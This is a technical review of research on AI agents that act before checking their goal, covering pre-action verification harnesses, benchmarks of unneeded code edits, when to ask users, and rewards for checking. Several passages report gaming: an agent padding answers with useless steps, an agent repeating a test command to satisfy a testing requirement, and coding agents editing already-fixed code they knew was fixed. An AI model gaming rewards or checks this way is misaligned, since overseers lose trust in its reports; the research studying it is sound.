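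The action runs unless the model confirms at least one suspicion, so suspicions that it dismisses or defers don't stop the action. The model must list all its suspicions before it looks anything up, then give a verdict on each one. This prevents it from raising only suspicions that seem easy to dismiss, or from dropping one that turns out to be hard to dismiss.

In an AppWorld task that Oh and colleagues use as an example, the user asks whether they have returned a crescent wrench this month or last month. The agent searches the names of returned products for "crescent wrench", finds nothing and proposes to answer no. ACCORD's grounding agent finds a returned "Craftsman 8-Inch Adjustable Wrench", notes that the name doesn't include "crescent", and approves the answer. BlackSwan's list includes the possibility that this product is a crescent wrench under another name. A lookup of the product's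 type confirms it, and the agent changes its answer to yes.

### The second batch of sticks

Neither ACCORD nor BlackSwan reports results on crafting, so applying them to the pickaxe example here is only an illustration. The agent has exactly the 3 planks and 2 sticks it needs for its second pickaxe, but it proposes to make 4 more sticks from 2 of the planks.

A check that looks for reasons to craft more sticks might test whether the recipe is correct, whether the agent has 2 planks and whether pickaxes need sticks. All three are true, so the action passes. A careful check could also test whether the task still requires more sticks, and would then reject the action, but the first three results give no sign that this test is needed.

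A check that looks for faults begins with the action's expected effect, which here is 4 more sticks so that the agent can make the second pickaxe. The model might then identify two possible faults, that the agent already has enough sticks or that crafting more will leave too few planks. The inventory and the pickaxe recipe confirm both. The harness does not run the crafting action, and the agent can propose making the pickaxe instead.

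This outcome depends on the model doubting the right thing. If it only doubts whether the agent has enough planks to make the sticks, the inventory will show that it does, and the craft will run. The demand calculation doesn't have this weakness, because it gives the same answer every time.

### Results on AppWorld

Oh and colleagues compared the methods on AppWorld using Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, with and without its extended reasoning, or "thinking", mode. The ordinary set has 168 tasks, and the challenge set has 417 harder ones. The original code for ACCORD wasn't available, so they rebuilt it from its description. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

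| Method | Ordinary tasks, thinking on | Challenge tasks, thinking on | Challenge tasks, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 72.4 | 58.4 | 48.0 |
| ACCORD, rebuilt | 79.4 | 63.5 | 55.0 |
| ACCORD, as published | 81.5 | 69.8 | – |
| BlackSwan | 88.3 | 84.7 | 81.5 |

BlackSwan had the best result in every column. On the challenge tasks, it did better without thinking than the other methods did with thinking, so longer reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

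The size of BlackSwan's lead over ACCORD is less certain. The rebuilt ACCORD had one worked example in its prompt, like the other methods in the table. With three examples, it completed 71.9% of the challenge tasks with thinking on, which reduces the gap from 21 points to 13. BlackSwan also has features besides its three stages. For example, if the agent tries to use a tool whose documentation it hasn't read, the harness looks up the documentation first.

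An ablation, in which the researchers changed parts of the method one at a time, helps to separate these effects. They varied whether the model looked for support or for faults, and whether it had to write out its list before testing. The percentages are for the challenge tasks with thinking off:

| What the model looks for | List written out first | No written list |
|---|---|---|
| Ways the action could be wrong | 81.6 | 72.7 |
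| Conditions the action requires | 76.0 | 72.6 |

Looking for faults added 5.6 points when the model first wrote down its suspicions, but made almost no difference otherwise. The weakest version still scored 24.6 points above ReAct, so most of the improvement came from features that all four versions share. The table can't show how much of that came from checking rather than from other parts of the harness.

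BlackSwan also raised the success rate in WebShop, from 38.1% with ReAct to 50.8%. In ALFWorld the agent already succeeded 98.8% of the time, which left little room for improvement.

### How often the checks reject

BlackSwan rejected 54.4% of the actions it checked, and the rebuilt ACCORD rejected 8.4%. Their instructions explain part of the difference, since ACCORD approves an action unless it finds a conflict, while BlackSwan starts by looking for one. On failed tasks, BlackSwan also made 0.91 lookups per check that the agent hadn't already made, compared with 0.26 for ACCORD. The checker's lookups never reached the app where the mistake was in 53.1% of ACCORD's failures and 11.3% of BlackSwan's.

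The overall success rate shows that the rejections helped more than they hurt, but nobody judged each one individually, so the number of rejected actions that were actually wrong is unknown. A needless rejection requires another draft and another check, and it can cause a failure if the agent replaces a good action with a bad one.

If a request has two reasonable meanings, the model can't look up which one the user intended, and it may raise the same suspicion about every new draft. Oh and colleagues suggest asking the user when a suspicion recurs.

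### Steps that the agent never proposes

A pre-action check starts when the agent proposes an action. If the agent never proposes a necessary step, the harness has no action to check. In the black-dye loop described earlier, the agent had all its ingredients but issued no craft command, so a check triggered by crafting would never have run.

Omissions of this kind were the most common error for every method that Oh and colleagues tested on the challenge tasks. With thinking enabled, BlackSwan left 16.1 required changes undone per 100 tasks and ACCORD left 24.9. BlackSwan can catch an omission in two ways.

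The first is to ask whether a proposed action covers everything it should. In one task, the user wanted to disable the alarms for meetings that colleagues had cancelled by email. The agent searched for "cancel meeting", found two emails and proposed changing two alarms. BlackSwan suggested that somebody might have cancelled in different words, searched for other phrases and found an email titled "Skip this time?", which led to a third alarm. ACCORD's grounding agent also looked for missed emails before the agent finished, but it searched for "cancel" again, so it found no other cancelled meetings.

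The second is a separate check when the agent declares the task finished. Ending a task is itself an action, so the harness can hold it back. BlackSwan then checks which parts of the user's request remain undone, instead of checking what is wrong with the action. To help, the harness keeps a list that matches phrases in the request to tools that could carry them out, and flags any listed tools that change records and that the agent hasn't called.

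BlackSwan rejected the final action in 20.7% of the tasks that failed and 2.9% of those that succeeded. Some of its rejections in successful tasks may be why those tasks succeeded, but it did not reject the final action in most failed tasks. ACCORD's figures were 1.8% and 4.1%, so its rejections at this stage gave no useful warning of failure.

A final check also runs only if the agent tries to finish. To catch an agent that loops until its turns run out, the harness would have to start a check after a set number of turns without progress.

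### What the checks cost

The rule-based checks take very little time or compute. Althoubi's program took a median of 2.55 milliseconds per shell command and made no model calls, although reading a tool's help pages for the first time sometimes took a few seconds.

A model-based check needs several extra calls for each write action. Oh and colleagues measured the cost on five models, applying the same token prices to all of them. The table shows the percentage of challenge tasks completed, with thinking on, and the average cost per task:

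| Model | ReAct | ACCORD, rebuilt | BlackSwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.4%, $0.047 | 63.5%, $0.130 | 84.7%, $0.447 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.0%, $0.053 | 63.1%, $0.121 | 73.9%, $0.302 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 77.5%, $0.041 | 76.7%, $0.076 | 83.5%, $0.363 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 15.8%, $0.092 | 13.7%, $0.175 | 34.8%, $0.292 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.2%, $0.154 | 8.6%, $0.269 | 27.6%, $0.359 |

ACCORD did worse than ReAct on three of the five models while costing nearly twice as much. The difference for GLM-5.3-Flash is only about three tasks in a single run, which could easily be chance. The loss is clearer for Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, which also fell from 23.2% to 14.9% on the ordinary tasks. The same model chose the actions and checked them, and a weak model is worse at checking. But BlackSwan more than doubled Qwen3-4B's success rate under the same condition, so a small model can check its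 own actions usefully if the procedure suits it.

BlackSwan cost between 2.3 and 9.4 times as much as ReAct. On four of the five models, the extra cost was roughly $1.00 to $1.50 per additional task completed. It was more than $5 on GLM-5.3-Flash, which performed best of the five without checks, because the harness checks every write action even when the agent would have succeeded anyway.

With Qwen3.5-27B, the model's output accounts for only about 8% of BlackSwan's cost per task. The rest comes from resending the agent's long history to the model for every stage and every lookup. These figures assume that the resent tokens are charged at full price, so a provider that discounts repeated text would reduce the cost considerably. Turning off thinking reduced the cost only from $0.447 to $0.366 per task.

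A harness can also save money by running the rules first. If a program rejects a craft because the ingredients are missing, or because the goal requires no more of the item, the harness can skip the model call that would look for further faults.

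## Instructing and training agents to check first

Developers can also instruct or train the agent itself to check the goal before acting. Adding an instruction takes almost no work, and training is done once, whereas separate checks add model calls to every write action. But most studies of these remedies report only whether agents completed their tasks, so it is unclear whether the remedies reduce premature action.

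### Telling a coding agent that it may do nothing

FixedBench, from *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, counts unneeded write actions directly. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) took 200 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, applied the correct fix to each program, and then gave an agent the original report. The agent should leave the program alone. It may add tests or edit comments and documentation, but any other change counts as a failure. Agents in real use will often face this situation, since up to 49% of bug reports can be duplicates.

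Five recent models made unneeded changes in 35% to 65% of the tasks. They could have noticed that the problem had already been fixed, because the test environment worked and the fix was the latest entry in the project's change history.

Gloaguen and colleagues then varied the prompt for two of the models. Reproducing a bug means triggering the reported fault, which shows whether it is still there. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the agent correctly left the program alone:

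| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or report that it is gone and change nothing | 80.5 | 88.5 |

Telling the agent to check first didn't help Sonnet 4.6 and made GPT-5.4 mini worse. The wording may explain this, because an agent told to reproduce a bug and then fix it has no correct way to finish if the bug is gone. The last prompt includes a correct way to finish in that case.

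A language model's classification of Sonnet 4.6's tool calls supports this explanation. The agent recognised that the bug was already fixed in 79.5% of runs with the third prompt and 81.0% with the fourth, so the two prompts were almost equally good at revealing the fact. But with the third prompt it left the code alone in only 65.5% of runs. In at least 14% of runs, then, it recognised the fix and changed the code anyway. (These figures are approximate. When people labelled a sample of the runs, the classifier missed a quarter of their labels, and a fifth of its own were wrong.)

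Those unneeded edits don't fit the missing-facts form of premature action, because the agent had the decisive fact. The unneeded edits Sonnet 4.6 made when it had only the bug report fit it better. In that setting, it reproduced the bug before editing in 49.2% of the runs that ended correctly and 30.0% of those that ended in an unneeded change. It checked the change history in 63.8% of the correct runs and 31.4% of those with an unneeded change. FixedBench's overall failure rate combines both kinds of edit.

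More reasoning had no significant effect. As GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort rose from low to extra high, its rate of correct abstention went from 61.5% to 65.8%. The main test, also run at extra high, gave 60.5%, so two results at the same setting differed by more (5.3 points) than the results at the lowest and highest settings (4.3 points). Providing a ready-made test for the fixed bug raised the rate somewhat, to 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini and 72.7% for Sonnet 4.6.

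The fourth FixedBench prompt succeeded, but a warning about missing evidence had no clear effect in SafeActBench. That warning gave the agents a general principle, whereas the FixedBench prompt specifies a test to run and what to do if the bug is gone.

### When the bug is only partly fixed

The fourth prompt did no measurable harm on ordinary bugs that nobody had fixed. Sonnet 4.6 repaired 72.5% of them with the prompt and 72.0% with the bug report alone. GPT-5.4 mini repaired 65.5% with the prompt and 60.8% with the bug report alone.

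The harm appeared when somebody had tried to fix the bug and failed. Gloaguen and colleagues applied faulty patches by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, to 150 programs that still needed repair:

| Result on partly fixed code | Sonnet 4.6, report only | Sonnet 4.6, fourth prompt | GPT-5.4 mini, report only | GPT-5.4 mini, fourth prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly changed nothing | 70.7% | 81.3% | 77.3% | 93.6% |
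| Fixed the bug | 8.7% | 6.0% | 5.3% | 2.9% |

The agents did poorly on this task even without the fourth prompt. On the same bugs without the faulty patches, they succeeded 27.3% and 24.4% of the time. With only the bug report, both left partly fixed code unchanged more often than fully fixed code. The two sets of tasks differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests the agents often couldn't tell a good fix from a bad one.

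A faulty patch may make the reported example work while other cases still fail. An agent that tests only that example will conclude that the bug is gone. An instruction to check should therefore cover the full requirement, as a goal check does, and not just one symptom.

Lin and colleagues describe a more structured procedure. Before acting, the agent writes down the unresolved questions whose answers could change the action, its target or its arguments. It then submits up to three lookups at a time, each tied to a question. When it decides, it marks the evidence on each question as supported, missing or violated and cites the lookups behind that judgement. This makes omissions easier to see in the log, but the model still makes the judgements and can mark something as supported when it isn't.

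Instructing an agent to check first makes a check more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, written skill files made the least compliant models more likely to log a verification before a write, but task success did not change significantly. A hard rule in the harness eliminated unverified writes.

### When to ask the user

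Sometimes only the user has the missing fact. An agent writing a quarterly report could take 30 actions on the wrong table because the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar quarters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how the value of an answer changes during a run. They removed information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at a fixed point, after 10% to 90% of the number of actions the agent usually needed with full instructions. The agent couldn't ask for the information, so the results don't depend on whether it noticed that something was missing.

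Their model of the problem sets an upper limit on the value of an answer at time t:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing information. If an answer at the start would have raised the success rate by 40 percentage points, and half of the actions since then depended on it, the answer can now add at most 20 points. This limit assumes the agent can't undo those actions.

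The table shows the percentage of tasks completed at least once in three attempts, for two kinds of missing information: goals (what the agent should produce) and inputs (the data it should use). MCP-Atlas tests short sequences of tool calls, and SWE-Bench Pro tests code repair.

| Missing information | Given at the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
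| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |

Gulati and colleagues recommend that agents settle the goal within the first few actions and ask about inputs before the halfway point. The advice is sensible, but the steep drop in the benefit of learning the goal later comes from only 18 pairings of model and task on MCP-Atlas. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal 90% of the way through still raised success by 25 points, perhaps because an agent can rewrite its earlier code. On a third benchmark, which simulates a company, learning the goal made no reliable difference at any point. They also conclude that getting an answer after the midpoint is worse than getting none, but these figures don't support that as a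 general rule.

Another measure is the share of actions before the answer that didn't appear in runs with full instructions. On MCP-Atlas, this share rose from 38.4% when the answer came early to 52.9% when it came late. The measure is related to premature action, but it gives only an upper limit on wasted work because it includes read actions, some of which may have been useful.

Models that could ask questions did so at poor times. In 100 sessions each at the simulated company, GPT-5.2 asked in 52%, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Sonnet 4.5 but completed fewer of its sessions, 3% compared with 11%.

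An agent can try its own lookups first, since they may clarify the goal, but it should settle the goal before its first write action. In a crafting task, for example, it should ask whether "craft 3 pickaxes" means three more or three in total before it crafts any.

### Rules written from failed runs

A developer may not know in advance which instruction an agent needs. SynAct, the method from Liu, Li and Klinkner, finds out from the eight runs of each training task described earlier. It scores each point where the runs took different actions from the same state by

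I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

A is the action, O is the way the run ended, and H is entropy, a measure of how varied the endings are. Suppose four runs craft an item at some point and the other four fetch materials. The score is 0 if all eight runs end the same way, since the choice made no difference, and 1 bit if the crafting runs all end one way and the fetching runs all end another.

The score doesn't depend on which ending is correct, so SynAct can learn from tasks the agent never solves. With Qwen3-32B on TextCraft, it selected decisions from 49 tasks, including 20 in which every run had failed.

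From these decisions, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote four rules, including the recipe-tree rule mentioned earlier:

- Before crafting, verify that every ingredient is in the inventory, and get or craft whatever is missing.
- At the start, total the raw materials for the full recipe tree and collect them all.
- Never repeat the same command more than twice in a row. If it fails, check the inventory and change the plan.
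- Make intermediate items first, then combine them.

It also described the mistake these rules should prevent, which was trying to craft without all the ingredients. When the agent is tested, it first attempts the task without the rules. If it fails, it calls the same model again to check whether the failed run contains this mistake. If so, the agent tries again with the rules in its prompt.

SynAct can repeat the whole process to revise the rules. The results on 58 TextCraft tasks, all with recipe trees of depth 3, were:

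| Model | Without rules | After one round | Best of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 46.6% | 58.0% | 67.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.3% | 29.3% | 32.8% |
| Ministral 3B | 13.0% | 13.2% | 19.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.8% | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The figures in the last column are biased upward because they come from the round with the best test score. The scores without rules also varied by 3.4 to 8.5 percentage points between rounds, so the small gains are uncertain. Across four benchmarks and four models, one round added 8.3 points on average.

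Part of the gain comes from giving advice only after an attempt fails. On database questions, including the rules in every attempt turned 32 to 36 successes into failures, which can't happen when the rules are given only after a failure. When Liu, Li and Klinkner applied advice from two competing methods in the same way, it added 4.6 and 5.0 points, compared with 8.2 for SynAct's rules in the same settings.

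The choice of decisions mattered less than the method's design suggests. In an early comparison, SynAct's selection method gained 12.5 points and random selection gained 8.2. Under the final test procedure, four ways of selecting decisions gained between 6.6 and 7.6 points, apparently because they all exposed the same common mistakes. The choice of model to write the rules had a larger effect. On tasks where the agent used the rules, the average gain was 8.8 points when Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them and 4.9 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

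All these figures measure task success, not premature action. The rule about totals would prevent the unneeded second batch of sticks, but the comparisons don't separate its effect from the effect of the rule against repeating commands. An agent that wasted planks on that batch had all the ingredients for it, so the failed run might not match the description that triggers the rules.

The second attempt also requires a fresh start and a report that the first one failed. An agent that has refunded the wrong charge can't count on either, so it would need the rules in its prompt from the beginning, where they might disrupt tasks it would otherwise complete.

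### Testing rival explanations of a failure

Someone who expects premature action may see it in failures that have another cause. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example from TextCraft in *RESKILL*. The agent had to make spruce planks, and the recipe listed "1 spruce logs". The agent wrote "1 spruce log", and the environment rejected the crafting command. One possible explanation was that the agent had gone straight for the goal without checking what it needed, and another was that it hadn't copied the ingredient's name exactly.

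RESKILL tests such explanations by changing the agent's written instructions and running the task again:

1. A model lists possible explanations for the failure, and RESKILL gives them equal weight.
2. The model proposes several small changes to the instructions and records which explanations each change addresses.
3. RESKILL adds up the weights of the explanations that each change addresses and applies the change with the highest total.
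4. The agent tries the task again. If it fails, the model uses the new run to update the list.

In step 3, the score of a change q is

cov(q) = Σₕ b(h) C(q, h)

where b(h) is the weight of explanation h, and C(q, h) is 1 if the change addresses that explanation and 0 otherwise. With four explanations, each starts at 0.25, so a change that addresses two of them scores 0.5. Suppose the agent fails again, two of the old explanations still fit, and one new explanation appears. The old ones keep their 0.25 each, and the new one receives the 0.5 from the change that failed.

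For the spruce planks, RESKILL chose an instruction to copy item names and recipe commands exactly, and the agent succeeded on its next attempt. This is good evidence that the item name was the problem. An instruction to plan further ahead would have addressed a fault that wasn't stopping the agent.

Deng and colleagues compared RESKILL with two simpler methods, which serve as a partial ablation. Direct repair writes one change from the failed run. Hypothesis repair lists explanations first, but still writes only one change. The table shows the percentage of TextCraft tasks that the agent had solved after up to four repairs:

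| Model | Before repair | Direct repair | Hypothesis repair | RESKILL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.1 | 28.5 | 28.9 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.9 | 17.5 | 22.8 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-4B (easier tasks) | 47.4 | 48.1 | 49.3 | 50.7 |

With ALFWorld included, RESKILL beat direct repair by an average of 3.7 percentage points and hypothesis repair by an average of 3.3. Listing explanations therefore added little unless the method also compared several changes and tracked what had failed.

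The agent retries the same task that produced each change, so these scores don't show that the new instructions help with other tasks. Most of Qwen2.5-3B's large gain came from tasks that need no intermediate items, where its success rate rose from 29.9% to 85.8%, compared with a rise from 4.9% to 15.6% on tasks that need one more step. Deng and colleagues measured only task success, so the number of premature crafts before and after repair is unknown.

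Their starting instructions were to use exact names, follow the recipe chain and keep track of quantities. Even sound general advice like this can lower an agent's success rate. With the instructions, success on TextCraft rose from 42.4% to 47.4% for Qwen3-4B, but fell from 26.3% to 21.1% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 13.0% to 9.9% for Qwen2.5-3B.

### Training agents to explore

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explore their surroundings, whereas written rules leave the model itself unchanged. Their paper, *Look Before You Leap: Autonomous Exploration for LLM Agents* (unrelated to Althoubi's work of the same main title), addresses premature exploitation, in which an agent acts on what it already believes before learning enough about an unfamiliar environment.

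To measure exploration, they put an agent in an environment without a task for up to 100 steps. For each environment, a program lists M things that a good explorer could discover, such as places, objects and actions that work. The coverage score is the share that the agent finds:

ECC = (1/M) Σᵢ 1[cᵢ ∈ τ]

The term in the sum is 1 if the agent's run τ reveals item cᵢ, and 0 otherwise. If there are 20 items and the run reveals 5, the agent scores 25%.

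Across ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 89.5% coverage and Qwen3-4B averaged 28.5%. After ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell to 18.8%. This somewhat supports the hypothesis that rewarding only success discourages agents from investigating, though low coverage without a task doesn't prove that an agent will investigate too little when it has one.

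Ye and colleagues then mixed two kinds of runs in each round of training. In five runs out of six, the model had a task and received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the sixth, it had no task and its reward was the coverage score. The training method, GRPO, compares eight runs from the same starting point and strengthens the behaviour in those whose reward was above the average for the eight.

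They tested the trained models with and without an exploration phase before each task, after which the agent wrote a summary of what it had learned and used it during the task. The success rates on TextCraft were:

| Model and training | Straight to the task | Exploration first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, tasks only | 66.8% | 66.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mixed | 70.1% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, tasks only | 82.2% | 83.1% |
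| Qwen3-4B, mixed | 85.9% | 89.0% |

Mixed training helped even when the agent went straight to the task. An exploration phase helped models that had practised exploring but usually made no difference to the others. A very short phase could do harm, as in ALFWorld, where another model's success rate fell when it received notes from only ten steps of exploration.

The ratio of task runs to exploration runs in training also affected performance. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B succeeded 84.6% of the time after training on tasks alone, 90.5% with five task runs per exploration run, and 60.9% with ten exploration runs per task run.

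Ye and colleagues examined failed runs and found that mixed training reduced the share of repeated actions from 63.4% to 24.9% and raised the share of information-seeking actions from 1.0% to 7.5%. Recovery from errors rose from 0% to 20.1%. The agents therefore sought more information and got stuck less, but the study didn't count premature write actions, so these results don't directly show whether agents checked before making changes.

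The coverage score might encourage unneeded changes. An agent must carry out an action to get credit for discovering that it works, and in TextCraft this includes crafting intermediate items. If its materials were limited, an agent could use them up by trying recipes. For tasks with irreversible actions, it would be safer to reward only read actions or to let the agent explore a copy of the environment.

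### Rewarding checks and penalising unneeded changes

A reward can also discourage unneeded changes directly. *StateForge* (2026) compares the changes the agent leaves behind with those the task required:

R = matched changes / (required changes + unneeded changes)

An agent that makes both required changes but also cancels a subscription the user wanted to keep earns 2/3. A reward based only on whether the required changes were present would have given it full marks. But the formula uses only the final state, so it doesn't penalise a lucky guess.

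The training program has to examine the sequence of tool calls to reward checking. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2026) does this in a proof of concept for Atlassian's workplace software, with a reward that depends on the order and details of the calls. Such a reward can favour a lookup before a write, but it would need a list of requirements for each training task, like the hidden lists in SafeActBench, to ensure that the agent looks up the right object.

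*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) needs no such list because it penalises any step that returns an observation the agent has already seen in that run. If every refused action produces the same error message, the agent loses reward for each refusal after the first, so it learns to avoid actions whose preconditions aren't met. The penalty targets illegal actions rather than unneeded ones. In the pickaxe task, if the environment reports only what the agent has made, the penalty applies equally to an unneeded second batch of sticks and a necessary second pickaxe.

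A reward for checking can also teach an agent to run checks that serve no purpose. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that a coding agent required to fix and test its code repeatedly can satisfy the requirement by running the same test command several times. It therefore adds a program that can only subtract reward, which it does for repeated or empty commands, so the agent can't gain reward from the program itself.

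Research on when agents give their final answers shows the same difficulty. Search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs on SeekBench, a test cited by *DoGBench* (2026). *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trains agents to wait for sufficient evidence, but one of them, based on Qwen3.5-4B, learned to delay its answer with useless steps such as turning on the spot. Training accepted any step within 3.0 of the best available action, and in most tasks a useless step lowered the agent's score by only 0.2.

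New rules, including a limit on steps that bring no evidence, reduced the problem. On one set of games, the share of steps that added evidence rose from 21.2% to 28.0%. On another benchmark, RoboQuest, the agent answered with sufficient evidence in 71.3% of episodes, up from 68.8%, but it still failed to do so in more than a quarter of them. These figures directly measure premature answers, but not premature actions such as changing a customer's records.

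## Deciding how much checking is worth its cost

An agent that turns on the spot before answering delays its answer without learning anything. Even useful checks take time and money, and they sometimes block correct actions, so a designer has to decide which write actions are worth checking.

### When a check pays

Compare an agent that checks a proposed action with one that takes it unchecked. Let

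- p be the chance that the action is wrong
- d be the share of wrong actions that the check catches
- L be the loss avoided by catching one
- f be the share of right actions that the check blocks
- B be the loss from blocking a right action
- c be the cost of running the check.

On average, checking gains

p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·B − c

The agent pays c every time, whatever the check finds.

For example, suppose that p = 0.1, d = 0.6 and f = 0.05, and that B = 4 and c = 1 in agent steps. If a mistake wastes 20 steps, the gain is 1.2 − 0.18 − 1 = 0.02 steps, so the check barely breaks even. If a mistake wastes 100 steps, the gain is 6 − 0.18 − 1 = 4.82 steps.

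The gain from checking also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If a wrong action loses 100 steps, this check breaks even when about 2% of proposed actions are wrong. A check that helps a weak model may therefore waste steps on a strong one.

The same formula can show when to stop checking. Passing the first check lowers the chance that an action is wrong from 10% to about 4.5%. If a wrong action loses 100 steps, a second check would gain 1.49 steps and a third would lose 0.04, assuming the checks' errors are independent. A model that checks twice will probably miss some of the same errors both times, so even the second check may lose more steps than it saves.

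Real values for d and f are hard to get because someone has to judge whether each rejection was right. The value of c is easier to measure. It ranges from almost nothing for a rule in a short program to several model calls per write for Oh and colleagues' BlackSwan and Jiang and colleagues' ACCORD.

### The value of information

In decision theory, the value of information is the improvement a decision-maker can expect from learning something before choosing. Howard set out the idea in 1966. Information has value only if some possible result would change the choice.

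*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that rely on facts remembered from earlier sessions. It shows that a check can't reduce the expected loss if the agent will take the same action whatever the result. In the example above, the check flags 10.5% of actions. Of those, 57% are wrong, compared with 4.5% of the actions that pass. The overall error rate is still 10%, so the whole benefit comes from holding back the flagged actions.

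If a mistake wasted only 2 steps, the agent should take even a flagged action, because the expected loss would be about 1.1 steps from acting and 1.7 steps from a needless block. The check would then have no value, even if it took no steps.

Acting on the same remembered fact can risk a small or large loss, depending on the action. Wang and colleagues give the example of a delivery address stored sixty days ago. An agent can reasonably use it to send routine documents, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

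An agent can also decline to act, which the net-gain formula leaves out. Suppose that declining loses 10 steps, the action has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a check takes 1 step and is right 90% of the time. Under Wang and colleagues' model, the agent should act unchecked if a mistake would lose fewer than about 31 steps, and check first if it would lose between 31 and 720. Above 720 steps, it should decline without checking, because an action that passes the check still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, and that risk is too great to justify the check.

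Their system, AMV-Guard, estimates these quantities for each write and runs a check only if the expected benefit exceeds the cost. When only the size of the loss varied, it checked 0% of low-loss actions, 15.8% of medium-loss ones and 62.8% of high-loss ones. On ToolSandbox, a simulation of everyday tool use, AMV-Guard let no harmful actions through and carried out every action that was safe as first proposed. Its checks cost 38% less than running every available check, which let harmful actions through in 23.7% of cases.

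The same reasoning applies to questions for the user, whose time is part of c. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks only when the expected benefit of an answer exceeds the user's effort in giving it. Across four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned rules for when to ask.

### Reversible and irreversible actions

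For a reversible action, L is the effort of undoing the mistake plus any damage done in the meantime. In the pickaxe task with unlimited planks, an unneeded batch of sticks adds two steps. At the illustrative rates above, a check would save 0.12 steps on average but take 1.18. With a fixed stock of 8 planks, crafting that batch makes the goal unreachable, so L is the value of the whole task.

The demand calculation is worth running in both cases. It uses no agent steps, and when each item has only one recipe, it catches every unneeded craft and blocks no needed ones. Even with unlimited planks, it would save 0.2 steps per craft at the same error rate. A harness should therefore check every write with reliable rules that need few or no agent steps, and keep checks that need many steps for writes that are hard to undo.

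An action isn't reversible in practice unless somebody notices the mistake. A programmer can easily undo a bad edit on the day it is made, but it is much harder once a month of other work depends on it. Since a premature write usually returns a success message, the estimate of L should allow for mistakes that go unnoticed. B can also be large. If the agent is paying a bill an hour before the deadline, a needless block may do more harm than the check could prevent.

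### Overthinking

Agents can also delay too long. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, define overthinking as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use feedback from the environment. They gave 19 models software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then scored about 3,900 runs from 0 to 10, without knowing whether the repairs had worked. It looked for three patterns:

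- planning at length while making little progress
- issuing several dependent actions at once, without waiting for the results
- ending the task because of what the agent predicts, without testing it.

Only the first of these is a form of delay. An agent that issues dependent actions all at once acts prematurely, because it hasn't seen the results that would justify the later ones. So a high overthinking score doesn't show that an agent should act sooner.

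Models with higher overthinking scores repaired fewer bugs, but this is a correlation, and hard bugs might cause both long deliberation and failure. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2. However, more reasoning did not mean more overthinking within OpenAI's o1, which scored 2.77 at low effort and 2.43 at high effort.

The overthinking scores were useful for choosing between runs. At high effort, o1 repaired 29.1% of the bugs for $1,400. At low effort it repaired 21.0% for $400. Running it twice at low effort and keeping the run with the lower score gave 27.3% for $800, whereas picking one of the two at random should give about 21%.

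### Reasoning effort in later models

Newer models often do better with more reasoning. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents as colleagues in a simulated organisation, raising effort from low to the highest setting increased the pass rate by 26.3 percentage points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 13.5 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Lower effort doesn't always save tokens. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 used 13,274 tokens per solved task at low effort and 9,741 at medium.

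But higher effort doesn't reliably help. In tests of slightly older models, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that higher effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. It also had no significant effect on unneeded edits in FixedBench.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared effort levels task by task for eight models. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from high to extra-high effort on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved at high effort. They ran each of these tasks only once per level, so chance may explain some of the failures.

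The extra cost is clearer. On software repairs that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average cost rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high, and the number of model calls nearly doubled. Part of the extra work was checking. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3, but the extra checks made no difference to whether it passed.

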